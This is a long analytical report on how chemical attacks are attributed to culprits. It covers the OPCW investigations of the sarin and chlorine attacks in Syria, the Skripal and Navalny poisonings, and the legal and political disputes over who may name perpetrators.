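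To trace the sarin, the IIT looked at the combination of impurities and by-products that its production method had left behind. Three laboratories analysed five samples of DF, the key ingredient, from Syria's stockpile. One laboratory then made sarin from two of those samples and from DF of its own for comparison. The resulting chemicals strongly matched those found at Lataminah and Khan Shaykhun. The IIT knew of no other state or group that had made sarin in this way.

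The IIT tested whether someone had stolen the sarin by looking for signs that Syria had lost control of its chemicals or bombs, and found none. Syria had repeatedly insisted that its stockpile was always under its control. It had also said that by November 2013 it had destroyed all its M4000s or used them as conventional bombs. These statements made it harder for the government to explain how M4000 fragments contaminated with sarin had reached Lataminah in 2017.

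The OPCW had never managed to verify Syria's account of its bombs. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article from the Syrian state news agency, reported that in September 2026 Syria's new authorities were destroying chemical weapons that the former government had not declared. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that inspectors had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs. This makes the former government's declarations less credible, but it does not link any of those bombs to Lataminah.

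The IIT also considered whether rebels could have planted old contaminated fragments from a weapons range. It identified one range where Syria had tested munitions with sarin up to 2009. Armed groups had come near it, but the IIT could not confirm that they had captured it, and it had information that Syria had tested the M4000 there with mustard gas instead of sarin. It would also have been strange for rebels to go to great trouble to stage an attack on 24 March and then barely publicise it. The FFM first heard about that attack while investigating Khan Shaykhun.

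Flight observations linked the bombs to the Syrian air force. On 30 March, observers recorded a Su-22, a Soviet-designed attack aircraft, leaving Shayrat airbase at 5:36 and returning at 6:03. Witnesses put the attack at about 6:00, but Shayrat is about 95 kilometres from Lataminah, so if this aircraft dropped the bombs, it must have done so a few minutes earlier. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in the area, which ruled out both Russia and the rebels.

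The chemical signature is the strongest link between the sarin and the Syrian state, but independent chemists cannot fully check it because the detailed analysis is in a classified annex that the OPCW shares only with its member states.

Chlorine has no comparable signature. After a cylinder broke through the roof of Lataminah's cave hospital on 25 March, samples supported the finding that someone had used chlorine but did not conclusively show its source. The IIT relied instead on the cylinder, the hole in the roof and accounts of a helicopter that had left Hama airbase. It also received information that the Tiger Forces were involved but could not corroborate it well enough, so it attributed the attack to the Syrian air force without naming that unit.

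### Nine years from attack to attribution at Kafr Zeita

The IIT's most recent investigation shows how it proceeds when it cannot identify the user from the chemical. On the evening of 1 October 2016, a yellow gas cylinder struck the top of a cave system near Kafr Zeita, a rebel-held town about 30 kilometres north of Hama. Rebel fighters were using the caves, and a hospital occupied another cave about 300 metres away. The IIT identified 62 people with symptoms, of whom 35 received hospital treatment and none died.

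The OPCW obtained the cylinder in April 2017, but the FFM did not publish its finding of use until 31 January 2022, more than five years after the attack. The IIT opened its investigation in March 2024, and the OPCW (2026) published the result on 21 January 2026. The IIT's work took less than two of the nine years between the attack and that publication. By the time the investigation began, some witnesses struggled to remember details or find documents, and an explosion had destroyed the hospital.

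The Assad government fell during the investigation, and its successor let the IIT into Syria for the first time. Security and practical problems still kept the team away from Kafr Zeita. Experts advised that a visit would probably reveal little after so long.

The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files (over 980 gigabytes). They assessed 53 witness statements, more than half of which the FFM had taken earlier, and data from 13 samples. They also brought in nine outside experts and specialists, choosing people who had not worked on the incident before. The toxicologists received anonymised accounts of symptoms, which protected the witnesses and reduced the risk of bias.

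The team began with four scenarios:

- Someone released a real chemical and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack.
- Nobody used a chemical weapon, and people planted an empty commercial cylinder and pretended to be ill.
- An aircraft dropped a chemical weapon.
- Someone launched or released a chemical weapon from the ground.

For each scenario, the investigators also asked whether a commander had organised the operation or a rogue unit had acted alone. They ruled out a launch from the ground fairly easily, because the cylinder had no sign of a rocket motor and was far too large for any artillery known to be in use in the war.

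### Testing whether someone staged the attack

The IIT took 12 new samples from the metal, paint and broken brass valve to test whether the cylinder had been empty. Rust from the neck contained about seven times as much chloride as rust from the body. A compound that forms when chlorine reacts with this type of paint was 21 times more concentrated near the neck than further down. Both patterns fit gas escaping from the top.

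The valve helped identify the gas. Photographs from the morning after the attack show that the valve's broken brass had turned red-brown. A forensic laboratory exposed similar brass to several chemicals, and chlorine gas produced the same colour within 30 minutes. Bleach turned the brass black-green, while hydrochloric acid caused only slight browning. The IIT concluded that a forger would have needed skilled chemists and several chemicals to imitate all the traces on an empty cylinder. It found no evidence that anyone had done this.

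The IIT used the same colour to test whether someone had reused a cylinder from an earlier attack. A pale layer of corrosion gradually covers red-brown brass. At Saraqib, the colour was visible less than 12 hours after the attack, but the surface had changed by the time the FFM photographed it 14 days later. The brass at Kafr Zeita was still red-brown, so the cylinder had probably released its gas only recently. This comparison cannot establish the exact day, so the IIT also looked for reports of other chlorine attacks nearby in the preceding period and found none.

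These tests do not rule out that someone brought a full cylinder to the valley and broke it open there, because real chlorine would have left the same chemical traces. The physical damage is the main evidence against this. An impact expert found that the bulging at the cylinder's nose was typical of a high-speed collision and would have been extremely difficult to reproduce with explosives or pressure. The FFM had also found no traces of explosives on the cylinder.

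The chlorine cylinder had a metal frame with three stabilising fins, a design that investigators had not previously documented but that later became standard in attacks the IIT attributed to Syrian forces. The IIT also argued that someone trying to frame the government would more likely have copied a weapon it was already known to use. The argument is sensible, but it depends partly on the IIT's own earlier findings, so a reader who rejects its conclusions on Saraqib and Douma has less reason to accept it.

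### From the damage to a helicopter

The impact expert used computer simulations to estimate the cylinder's speed. The best match was 120 metres per second, at an angle within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the ground. Nobody could have reached that speed by throwing the cylinder from the side of the valley, which is only 20 to 30 metres high. Even without air resistance, an object that falls 30 metres reaches only about 24 metres per second.

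A second expert simulated more than 40,000 drops from different heights and at different aircraft speeds to see which ones produced the right impact. A simple calculation gives similar results. If air resistance is ignored, the height of the drop is

h = (v² − u²) / 2g

where v is the speed at impact, u is the aircraft's forward speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Air resistance slows the cylinder, so the real drop must start somewhat higher.

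| Aircraft | Forward speed | Height without air resistance | Height in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow helicopter | 10 m/s | About 730 m | More than 800 m |
| Helicopter near top speed | 70 m/s | About 480 m | More than 550 m |
| Very slow aeroplane | 110 m/s | About 120 m | No more than 150 m |

The simulations therefore did not exclude an aeroplane, but the IIT rejected that option for other reasons. The pilot would have had to fly unusually low and slowly from north-west to south-east, so that the cylinder hit a steep upward slope. No witness described that route, and 20 people said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The improvised frame also seemed too weak to hang safely from the outside of an aircraft, so a crew had probably pushed the cylinder out of a cargo bay.

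Few helicopters in Syria could carry a cylinder of this size and let a crew push it out in flight. After comparing their specifications, the IIT concluded that the aircraft was an Mi-8/17, a Soviet-designed transport helicopter. As at Douma, this finding ruled out the rebels but not Russia, whose air force also flew the Mi-8/17.

### From the helicopter to a commanding unit

The IIT next looked for the helicopter's base. It considered 13 airfields within range and excluded six that opposition forces held. It also excluded Aleppo's airport, which it thought was too close to the front line for such a mission. Satellite images from August to October 2016 showed Mi-8/17s at only four of the remaining six: Khmeimim, Shayrat, T4 and Hama.

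The IIT chose Hama mainly on the evidence of witnesses, including at least five spotters, people who watched airbases and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn of raids. Former pilots and military experts also helped the IIT assess the options. Satellite images showed four working Mi-8/17s at Hama on 13 September and five on 5 October. This established that the base had suitable aircraft, but not that one had flown the mission.

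The flight evidence is the least secure part of the reasoning. In September 2025 Syria's new authorities gave the IIT Hama's flight records for the day of the attack, which showed no Mi-8/17 taking off at the right time. Experts told the IIT that Syrian forces might have left a chemical mission out of the official records to keep it secret. That is plausible, but it could also explain a missing entry at any other base. The IIT also had recordings said to be of the pilot speaking to Hama's controllers, but could not authenticate them.

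The helicopter's base matters because it helps to distinguish Syria from Russia. Khmeimim was Russia's main airbase in Syria, whereas the Mi-8/17s at Hama belonged to a Syrian squadron. If the spotters were wrong about Hama, the case against the Syrian air force in particular would be weaker, but the case against the rebels would hardly change. The IIT said it had no information that any force other than the Syrian air force had operated the helicopter. It also found no sign that another member state was involved.

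The helicopters at Hama formally belonged to the 255th Squadron of the 63rd Helicopter Brigade. The IIT concluded from documents and at least one witness statement that the air force had placed several of them under the Tiger Forces, who were leading the defence of Hama. It had found the same arrangement in earlier investigations. It therefore attributed the attack to a Syrian air force helicopter that had flown from Hama under the control of the Tiger Forces and their commander, then a colonel.

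The IIT could not establish who had ordered this chlorine drop. It had information that the General Command, under the president's authority, had allowed operational commanders to use chlorine by that stage of the war, and it found no evidence that a rogue unit had acted alone.

### What the IIT leaves to others

The IIT uses "perpetrator" for any person, group or government directly or indirectly involved in an attack. The word does not imply a criminal conviction. The OPCW states that the team has no authority to decide individual criminal responsibility or make a final finding of non-compliance. The team passes its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and its evidence to the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, a UN body that prepares case files for courts.

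The IIT also separates naming a unit from naming individuals in public. The published version of the Kafr Zeita report identifies the Tiger Forces but blacks out their commander's name. For the Lataminah report, the OPCW placed the missing names in a classified annex for member states.

A criminal court would need more than the IIT has published. In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026), founder of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, argues that Syrian prosecutors should not charge a detainee with chemical weapons offences unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. For Kafr Zeita, prosecutors would have a well-documented incident and a unit whose commander the IIT has identified. They would still have to prove what that commander knew and ordered, or who was aboard the helicopter.

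Syria has given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the former government's chemical weapons programme, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), another article from the state news agency. Any orders or loading records among them could supply evidence that the Hama flight records did not.

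## How governments name the culprit after a laboratory finding

Outside Syria, no OPCW team has standing authority to name a culprit, so governments do it. In three poisonings since 2018, laboratories identified a chemical and governments then blamed Russia. Blood tests can show that a victim absorbed a nerve agent, but to blame a state, a government also has to argue that the state could make or obtain the agent, could reach the victim and had a reason to attack, and that no other suspect fits as well.

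### Britain's accusation over Salisbury

In 2006 a Russian court convicted Sergei Skripal, a former GRU military intelligence officer, of treason. He came to Britain in a prisoner exchange four years later and settled in Salisbury, where he and his daughter Yulia collapsed on 4 March 2018. Scientists at nearby Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory, identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists secretly developed from the 1970s.

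Eight days later the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that Russia was highly likely to be responsible. Only one of her four reasons, the identity of the agent, came from the laboratory. She also argued that Russia had made Novichoks before and could still do so, had a record of assassinations, and regarded some defectors as legitimate targets. She allowed for one alternative, that Russia had lost control of the agent and someone else had used it, and demanded an explanation by the end of the next day.

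That alternative had a precedent in 1995, when a similar nerve agent killed a Moscow banker, Ivan Kivelidi, and a chemist from the state programme told investigators that he had sold some of the poison. May ruled the alternative out on 14 March because Moscow had offered no credible explanation. The lack of an explanation was weak evidence, since an innocent government might also refuse to answer an ultimatum.

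On 3 April Gary Aitkenhead, Porton Down's chief executive, told Sky News that his scientists had identified a military-grade Novichok but had not established its precise source. He said the government had combined their results with other information, including intelligence. His account was consistent with what May had told Parliament, but not with what her foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, had said. When the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle asked Johnson how Britain knew that the agent came from Russia, he had replied that the people at Porton Down were "absolutely categorical". He had presented the government's inference as a laboratory result, which made it easier for Russian officials to argue that Britain had no case.

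The OPCW's team arrived in Salisbury on 19 March, after Britain had accused Russia. It took samples from the Skripals, a police officer and several contaminated places. On 12 April the OPCW reported that laboratories abroad had confirmed Porton Down's identification and found the agent to be very pure. Hughes (2025), the retired judge who later chaired a public inquiry into the case, took the view in *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* that a modern, well-equipped laboratory could perhaps make such an agent, but would struggle to reach this purity, or to work safely, without the kind of facilities that a state has.

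High purity points to a skilled producer but leaves less evidence of who that producer was. The Salisbury agent contained almost no impurities, whereas impurities had helped the IIT trace the Lataminah sarin. Russia had never declared any Novichoks, so the OPCW also had no declared Russian stock to compare the agent with.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Britain published part of its intelligence case on 13 April, in a letter from Mark Sedwill, the national security adviser, to NATO's secretary-general. Sedwill argued that only Russia had the technical means, the operational experience and the motive. He wrote that Russia had produced and stockpiled small quantities of Novichoks after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and had studied how to apply nerve agents to door handles. The second claim matched the attack, in which the attackers put Novichok on the handle of Sergei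 Skripal's front door. Sedwill also wrote that GRU hackers had targeted Yulia Skripal's email accounts in 2013. Readers had to take his word for the intelligence, but his claims were much more specific than May's reference to Russia's record.

In September 2018 prosecutors charged two men who had travelled to Britain as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. Prosecutors later charged a third man, known as Sergey Fedotov. No court has tested the evidence, because all three remain in Russia, which has no extradition treaty with Britain, according to IntelliNews' *Britain imposes sanctions on Russian military intelligence over Salisbury poisoning*. The charges concerned only the individuals, so to blame the Russian state, Britain also had to show that the men worked for it.

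Cameras helped police reconstruct four walks that Petrov and Boshirov took in Salisbury over two days. Each began away from the city centre and took them close to Skripal's street. Before the police published these routes, the men told the Russian channel RT that they were tourists who traded in sports supplements and had wanted to see the cathedral and Stonehenge. Hughes found that both men had used false names and had links to the GRU.

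British scientists also swabbed the men's London hotel room in early May 2018. They found tiny traces of the same Novichok on a window latch and a basin, but also on the outside of the shaker used to process the swabs, so the laboratory might have contaminated its own evidence. Experts told the inquiry that the contamination could not have entered the sealed glass jars that held the swabs, and Hughes accepted their explanation. The men did not return to the hotel after the attack, so the traces link them to the agent before it reached Skripal's door. Hughes describes no OPCW sampling at the hotel, so this result appears to depend on British testing alone.

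Dawn Sturgess died on 8 July 2018 after spraying herself from a counterfeit perfume bottle in Amesbury, seven miles from Salisbury. Her partner, Charlie Rowley, had found the bottle and given it to her. The OPCW returned at Britain's request, and two foreign laboratories found the same Novichok chemical as in Salisbury in samples from Sturgess and Rowley and in the bottle, where it was 97–98% pure. The laboratories were working to strict time limits and did not compare batches. British scientists later compared them and judged it highly likely that the agent in both places came from the same batch.

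Rowley gave inconsistent accounts of where and when he found the bottle, so investigators could not trace it directly from the attackers to him. Hughes inferred the connection from the chemistry and the implausibility of two separate sources of Novichok in the same area within a few months.

### The Sturgess inquiry and Russia's objections

A British public inquiry cannot convict anyone, and Hughes made most findings on the balance of probabilities. He wrote that he was "sure" only where the evidence met the standard of a criminal court. He was sure that the Novichok in Salisbury and Amesbury came from one batch, that a state had produced it and that the state was Russia. He relied partly on evidence heard in secret and partly on evidence of who had used the agent. In the published evidence, the chemistry indicates only that the producer had a state's resources, and the attribution to Russia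 rests on the Soviet programme, the intelligence and the identity of the suspects.

He also concluded, according to GDN Online, that the operation "must have been authorised at the highest level, by President Putin". His wording suggests that he inferred this from the nature of the operation, and he does not say there that anyone had produced an order. When the UK government announced sanctions on the GRU in the press release *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin*, ministers described the same conclusion as a finding that Putin had "personally ordered" the agency's activity in Salisbury.

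Some of Russia's complaints were justified, although they did not affect the evidence about the attack. Johnson had presented a 2010 remark by Putin as a threat to kill traitors, but Hughes agreed with the Russian embassy that it was not one. He also accepted that Russian law does not expressly authorise assassinations abroad, although it could be read to allow a strike on an individual.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, made the more serious claim that one of the OPCW's laboratories had found a chemical absent from Russian nerve agents. The inquiry heard that the OPCW had added this chemical to check the laboratories' work. Russia also complained that Britain would not give it access to the samples. Hughes thought this unsurprising because a suspect might interfere with them or misrepresent the results. Without the samples, Russia could not repeat the tests, but the OPCW gave all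 member states, including Russia, a confidential report with the nerve agent's name and structure.

Moscow's main alternative explanation was that Britain had staged the attack to discredit Russia. Porton Down makes small amounts of chemical agents for defensive research, and Hughes assumed for the sake of argument that Britain had Novichok. The main problem with the theory was timing. Before the morning of 3 March, British officials could not have known that the two men would visit Salisbury. The evidence showed that nobody put the agent on the door handle until 4 March, and the officials could not have known that the men would come back that day. A staged attack would also have required the men to walk towards Skripal's house four times of their own accord.

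### The Novichok poisoning of Navalny in 2020

Alexei Navalny, then Russia's best-known opposition politician, fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow on 20 August 2020. The pilot landed in Omsk, where doctors put Navalny in a coma and said their tests had found no poison. Two days later a medical aircraft took him to the Charité hospital in Berlin. A German military laboratory identified a nerve agent from the Novichok group, and French and Swedish laboratories separately reached the same result.

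OPCW experts collected their own samples from Navalny in Berlin on 6 September. A month later the OPCW reported that its designated laboratories had found a nerve agent that was not on the treaty's list of controlled chemicals but was similar in structure to the Novichoks that were. Because the experts had taken the samples themselves, a mistake or manipulation in the German laboratory could not explain the result.

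The tests could not show where Navalny had absorbed the nerve agent. The best evidence was that he collapsed in Russia, two days before he left for Germany. If he was poisoned in Germany, something else must have caused the collapse. The doctors in Omsk suggested a metabolic disorder, but that would not explain the nerve agent in his body.

France and Germany said on 7 October that they saw no plausible explanation other than Russian involvement. When the European Union imposed sanctions a week later, it argued that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had been monitoring Navalny's movements in Siberia and that only the Russian state had access to such a nerve agent in Russia. It concluded that the FSB had probably been involved. Putin acknowledged in December that the security services had been watching Navalny, but denied that they had poisoned him. The claim that only the state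 had access was less secure, given the Kivelidi case.

That December, the online investigative group Bellingcat and several news organisations strengthened the case. The governments had argued that the FSB could have reached Navalny, and the journalists used telephone and travel records to name FSB officers who had been near him. These officers, some with chemical or medical training, had followed him on many trips. The FSB called the investigation a provocation.

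### Asking for an explanation under Article IX

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an explanation from another member whose compliance it doubts. Under paragraph 2, the doubting member asks the other state directly, and that state has ten days to reply. Russia used this procedure against Germany in September 2020, demanding test results and biological samples, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*.

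In October 2021, 45 states used the same procedure to question Russia. Among other things, the United States wanted to know whether Russia intended to cooperate with the OPCW, HSToday reported. Russia responded with its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Germany replied that Russia already had the information it needed to investigate, and France said its own analysis supported the German result, according to *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza.

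The Russian Federation (2021) asked why the other governments and the OPCW were hiding the chemical's formula from Russian specialists. Without the formula, Russian chemists could not search for it in the material from Omsk. The governments had a reason to be careful with the formula of an unlisted nerve agent, but that reason is less convincing if Russia had invented the agent, as they believed. Russian chemists could also have tested for the general effect of nerve agents on blood enzymes, which does not require a formula. The Omsk doctors said they had done this and found nothing.

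That contradiction made Russia's other objection important. The Russian Federation (2021) wanted OPCW experts to analyse the Omsk samples jointly with Russian specialists and compare the results with those from Berlin. Finding the agent in the Omsk samples would have directly proved that Navalny absorbed it before he left Russia. A negative result would have been harder to interpret because Russia had kept the samples. Arias offered to send a team at short notice and asked Russia to clarify its request, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Responds to Russian Federation Request Regarding Allegations of Chemical Weapons Use* (2020). The two sides never agreed on terms, and Russia rejected the OPCW's account of why.

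The Russian Federation (2022) also argued that it could not have made the agent because it had destroyed all its chemical weapons by 2017 under OPCW supervision. The OPCW did verify the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, but it could not verify the destruction of undeclared weapons, and Russia never declared Novichoks.

### The toxin in Navalny's remains

Navalny died in a Russian penal colony on 16 February 2024, and the authorities attributed his death to natural causes. Two years later Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) published the *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), which said that tests on samples from his body had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American poison dart frogs.

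The five governments said that the tests had "conclusively confirmed" the presence of epibatidine. They were less certain about the cause of Navalny's death, saying that poisoning was "highly likely" given the toxin's strength and the reported symptoms. They then argued that Russia had the "means, motive and opportunity" to poison him because he had died in a Russian prison.

The epibatidine finding is hard to explain innocently. The frog that produces the toxin does not live in Russia and stops producing it in captivity. In a statement published by the OPCW, Arias explained to the Executive Council that chemists have made epibatidine since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but abandoned the research because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. A prison doctor would therefore have had no ordinary medical reason to give it to a patient. The Czech Republic (2026) told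 the Council that no plausible benign explanation existed.

The remaining innocent explanation is that the samples were contaminated or did not come from Navalny. In their joint statement, the governments did not say who had taken the samples, how they had left Russia or how much epibatidine the laboratories had found. Navalny's widow, Yulia Navalnaya, had said in 2025 that allies had got samples abroad. Smuggling may have been the only option, and naming the people involved could endanger them, but outsiders cannot judge the chain of custody without these details.

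The OPCW does not appear to have tested the samples. In March 2026 Arias referred only to national investigations, and neither Britain nor the EU cited an OPCW result when they announced new sanctions over epibatidine in July. The five governments could ask the OPCW to send portions of their samples to designated laboratories. Matching results would settle whether the samples contain epibatidine but not resolve doubts about the chain of custody.

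### Russia's denial and the two treaties

Russia called the accusation absurd and argued that the OPCW was the wrong body to discuss it. Its ambassador to the organisation, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that toxins such as epibatidine fall under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, according to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations*.

A toxin can fall under both the biological treaty, as Tarabrin said, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Arias replied to the five governments on 2 March that any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses its toxic properties to kill or harm people. It makes no difference whether the chemical came from a frog or a laboratory. The Convention's list of the most strictly controlled chemicals includes two toxins from living things, ricin and saxitoxin, which is difficult to reconcile with Tarabrin's reading.

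The five governments accused Russia of breaking both the chemical and biological weapons treaties, but announced steps only under the chemical one. The biological treaty has no inspectorate, and a state that suspects a violation must complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The complaint would also have to include the supporting evidence, which Russia would then see. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* suggests that these obstacles may explain the governments' choice.

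On 5 March the five governments asked for clarification under paragraph 4 of Article IX. Under that paragraph, the Executive Council passes on the questions, and the accused state again has ten days to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting states can ask the Council to obtain more information or to have experts examine the information available. They can also seek a special session of the Council or, after 60 days, of the Conference. The procedure does not oblige the accused state to hand over prison records or samples.

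The Council's chairperson forwarded the questions the same day. After France and Russia made statements, representatives of nine states commented. The Council then decided only "to remain seized of the matter", as the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records. On 11 March the British government published *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, a speech in which its ambassador, Rampling, called for a comprehensive answer. Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026).

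In July, the two sides were still arguing about the quality of Russia's answers. Tarabrin told the Council that Russia had given every explanation on time and in the same style as the questions. He complained that some delegations wanted an admission of guilt and offered no facts, according to *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The complaint is partly fair because the governments have not published the laboratory data. But Russia has information that they lack, including the prison's records and the results of its own examination of the body.

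### Testing the argument from means, motive and opportunity

| | Skripal, 2018 | Navalny, 2020 | Navalny, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who confirmed the agent | Britain, then the OPCW | Germany, France and Sweden, then the OPCW | National laboratories |
| Means | Very pure agent from a group that Soviet chemists invented | Agent from the same group | Toxin that an ordinary laboratory could make |
| Opportunity | Suspects near the victim's house | FSB officers following the victim | Victim in a state prison |
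| Main rival explanation | Britain staged the attack | The poison entered his body outside Russia | Natural death and unreliable samples |
| Main evidence against it | The suspects' movements and the hotel traces | He collapsed before leaving Russia | Epibatidine has no ordinary use in medicine |

Means, motive and opportunity help identify suspects, but several suspects may have all three. Russia could use the same reasoning against Britain in the Skripal case. Porton Down could make nerve agents and was close to Salisbury, and Lavrov suggested that Britain's difficulties over leaving the EU had given it a motive. The British account is much stronger because of the evidence about two particular men, their movements and their hotel room.

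The evidence of means is weakest for Navalny's death. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, told Meduza that someone had probably made the epibatidine in an ordinary chemical laboratory. He also doubted that an inspection would find anything, since the people responsible could easily remove the traces first. A Novichok greatly narrows the range of likely producers. Epibatidine narrows it much less, because chemists in many countries could make it.

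Britain and the EU later offered more evidence that Russian state scientists had worked on the toxin, epibatidine. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2018/1544* (2026) names six researchers who had studied its synthesis or testing, most at the Signal Scientific Centre in Moscow. Two had previously worked with the Russian defence ministry's chemical defence bodies, and another is a colonel at its chemical defence academy. The UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny* cites a paper on epibatidine's toxicity by the director of GosNIIOKhT, the institute where Soviet chemists had developed Novichoks.

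This is good evidence that Russian state institutes knew how to make and test epibatidine, but much weaker evidence that they had made a weapon. For most of the six, the EU went directly from published research on epibatidine to concluding that the person was "involved in the development of epibatidine as a chemical weapon". Scientists elsewhere had published similar work for medical reasons. The institutes' military background makes a weapons purpose more plausible, but neither the EU nor Britain has published evidence that any of their epibatidine reached the prison. Britain's legal test for sanctions was also low. According to the FCDO's *Sanctions Notice* (2026), ministers needed only reasonable grounds to suspect involvement.

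Opportunity is the strongest part of the case. Prison staff controlled Navalny's food, medicine and visitors, so an outsider would have needed their help or an extraordinary failure of security. This probably explains why British ministers went further than the joint statement. The five governments wrote that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity, while Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said that *only* Russia had them. Her claim is convincing on opportunity but doubtful on means, and it is weak on motive because many people could have wanted Navalny dead.

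Navalny's death in custody does not establish who gave him the poison or that Moscow ordered it. A guard or another prisoner could have acted for someone else. Under the rules on state responsibility, Russia would be responsible if a guard abused official powers to poison him, even without orders, but not if a prisoner did it over a private grudge. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a human rights treaty that Russia has joined, said that an unnatural death in custody creates a presumption that the authorities are responsible, and that a state can rebut it only through a proper investigation. Russia can therefore bear legal responsibility for the death even if nobody establishes who poisoned him.

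## Who can authorise an international body to name the culprit

Any government can accuse another state of a chemical attack, but an international team needs a mandate to do so. The states that vote on the mandate may include the accused state and its allies. For Syria, the UN Security Council gave the first mandate in 2015. The OPCW's members gave another in 2018, after Russia had blocked further work through the Security Council.

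### Resolution 2235 and the Russian vetoes

On 7 August 2015 all 15 members of the Security Council, including Russia, voted for resolution 2235. It created the JIM for one year and limited it to incidents in which the FFM had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. Because of the time limit, any permanent member could later end the JIM's work by vetoing a renewal. Russia did not veto the first renewal. In November 2016 the Council extended the JIM for another year through resolution 2319, although the JIM had by then blamed the Syrian government for three attacks.

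Russia first vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the JIM reported on Khan Shaykhun. Russia argued that the Council should read the report before deciding. The JIM then blamed the Syrian government for that attack too. On 16 November Russia vetoed a second American draft. The next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal to keep the JIM for 30 more days, which 12 of the 15 members supported.

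Russia also proposed its own renewal, which would have set aside the Khan Shaykhun findings and required a new investigation at the site. Only four members voted for it. Russia's criticism of the investigation had some basis, since the JIM's investigators never visited the town. But someone had since filled the bomb crater with concrete, so a late visit would probably have revealed much less than an early one.

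On 10 April 2018, three days after the Douma attack, Russia vetoed an American draft for a successor to the JIM. A competing Russian draft, which also failed, would have let investigators collect evidence but left the Security Council to decide who was responsible. A permanent member could then have vetoed the naming of a particular culprit, as well as the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

No state has a veto in the other UN bodies that dealt with Syria. The Human Rights Council, whose 47 members decide by simple majority, set up a Commission of Inquiry in 2011. In September 2017 the commission blamed the Syrian air force for the Khan Shaykhun attack. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create the mechanism that prepares case files on Syria for courts. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers, and soon made the same objection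 to the OPCW's work on attribution.

### The OPCW vote of June 2018

After the JIM closed, governments that wanted more attributions turned to the OPCW. In January 2018 France launched a partnership against impunity for chemical attacks, supported by more than 40 states. That spring 65 states, about a third of the OPCW's members, requested a special session of the Conference. Arias described these events in a published statement to the Conference in November 2025.

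On 27 June 2018 the Conference adopted a British proposal by 82 votes to 24, according to Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote*. Russia had one vote and could not veto the proposal, which needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against it, or 71 of 106. Abstentions and absences did not count, so it passed with the support of fewer than half of the OPCW's members.

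Russia and China tried to reopen the matter at the Conference's regular session that November by proposing a working group to examine the new mandate. The Conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30. It also approved, by 99 votes to 27, a budget that included money for the new team.

### The legal dispute over the OPCW's powers

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not expressly task the Secretariat with identifying perpetrators. Tarabrin, the Russian ambassador, told the Executive Council in October 2025 that any such work exceeds the treaty and that the 2018 decision violated it. He also said that the decision concerned only Syria, according to the Russian state news agency TASS in *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

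If Russia is right, the OPCW's members needed to amend the treaty to allow attribution. An amendment fails if any state votes against it at the amendment conference, so Russia could have blocked one. Russia has also argued that attribution intrudes on the Security Council's powers.

Supporters rely on Article VIII of the treaty, which requires the Conference to review compliance and allows the Conference and the Executive Council to delegate functions to the Secretariat. Article XII lets the Conference restrict the rights of a state that breaks the treaty. Supporters argue that the Conference cannot do this work after a chemical attack without knowing who was responsible, so it may ask the Secretariat to find out.

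The International Court of Justice has never ruled on this dispute, but its opinions on other organisations offer support to both sides. In 1949 it held that the United Nations has powers not stated in its Charter if they are essential to its duties. In 1996 it refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO) about the legality of nuclear weapons, because the WHO's functions covered the weapons' health effects but not their legality. Identifying who used chemical weapons is much closer to the OPCW's central purpose than the legality of nuclear weapons was to the WHO's, so the 1949 opinion seems the better guide.

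The large majority for attribution in 2018 does not settle what the Chemical Weapons Convention means. In a 2014 case about whaling, the International Court of Justice held that resolutions adopted without Japan's support could not count as an agreement among all parties on how to interpret the whaling treaty. Because 24 states voted against the OPCW's decision, it is similarly hard to treat as an agreed interpretation. Its supporters therefore have to rely on powers the Conference already had.

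Russia's argument about the Security Council is less convincing. The UN Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace and security, but the Court said in 1962 that this responsibility was not exclusive. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives its own organs the job of dealing with violations, and it requires the Conference to take cases to the United Nations only when they are especially grave.

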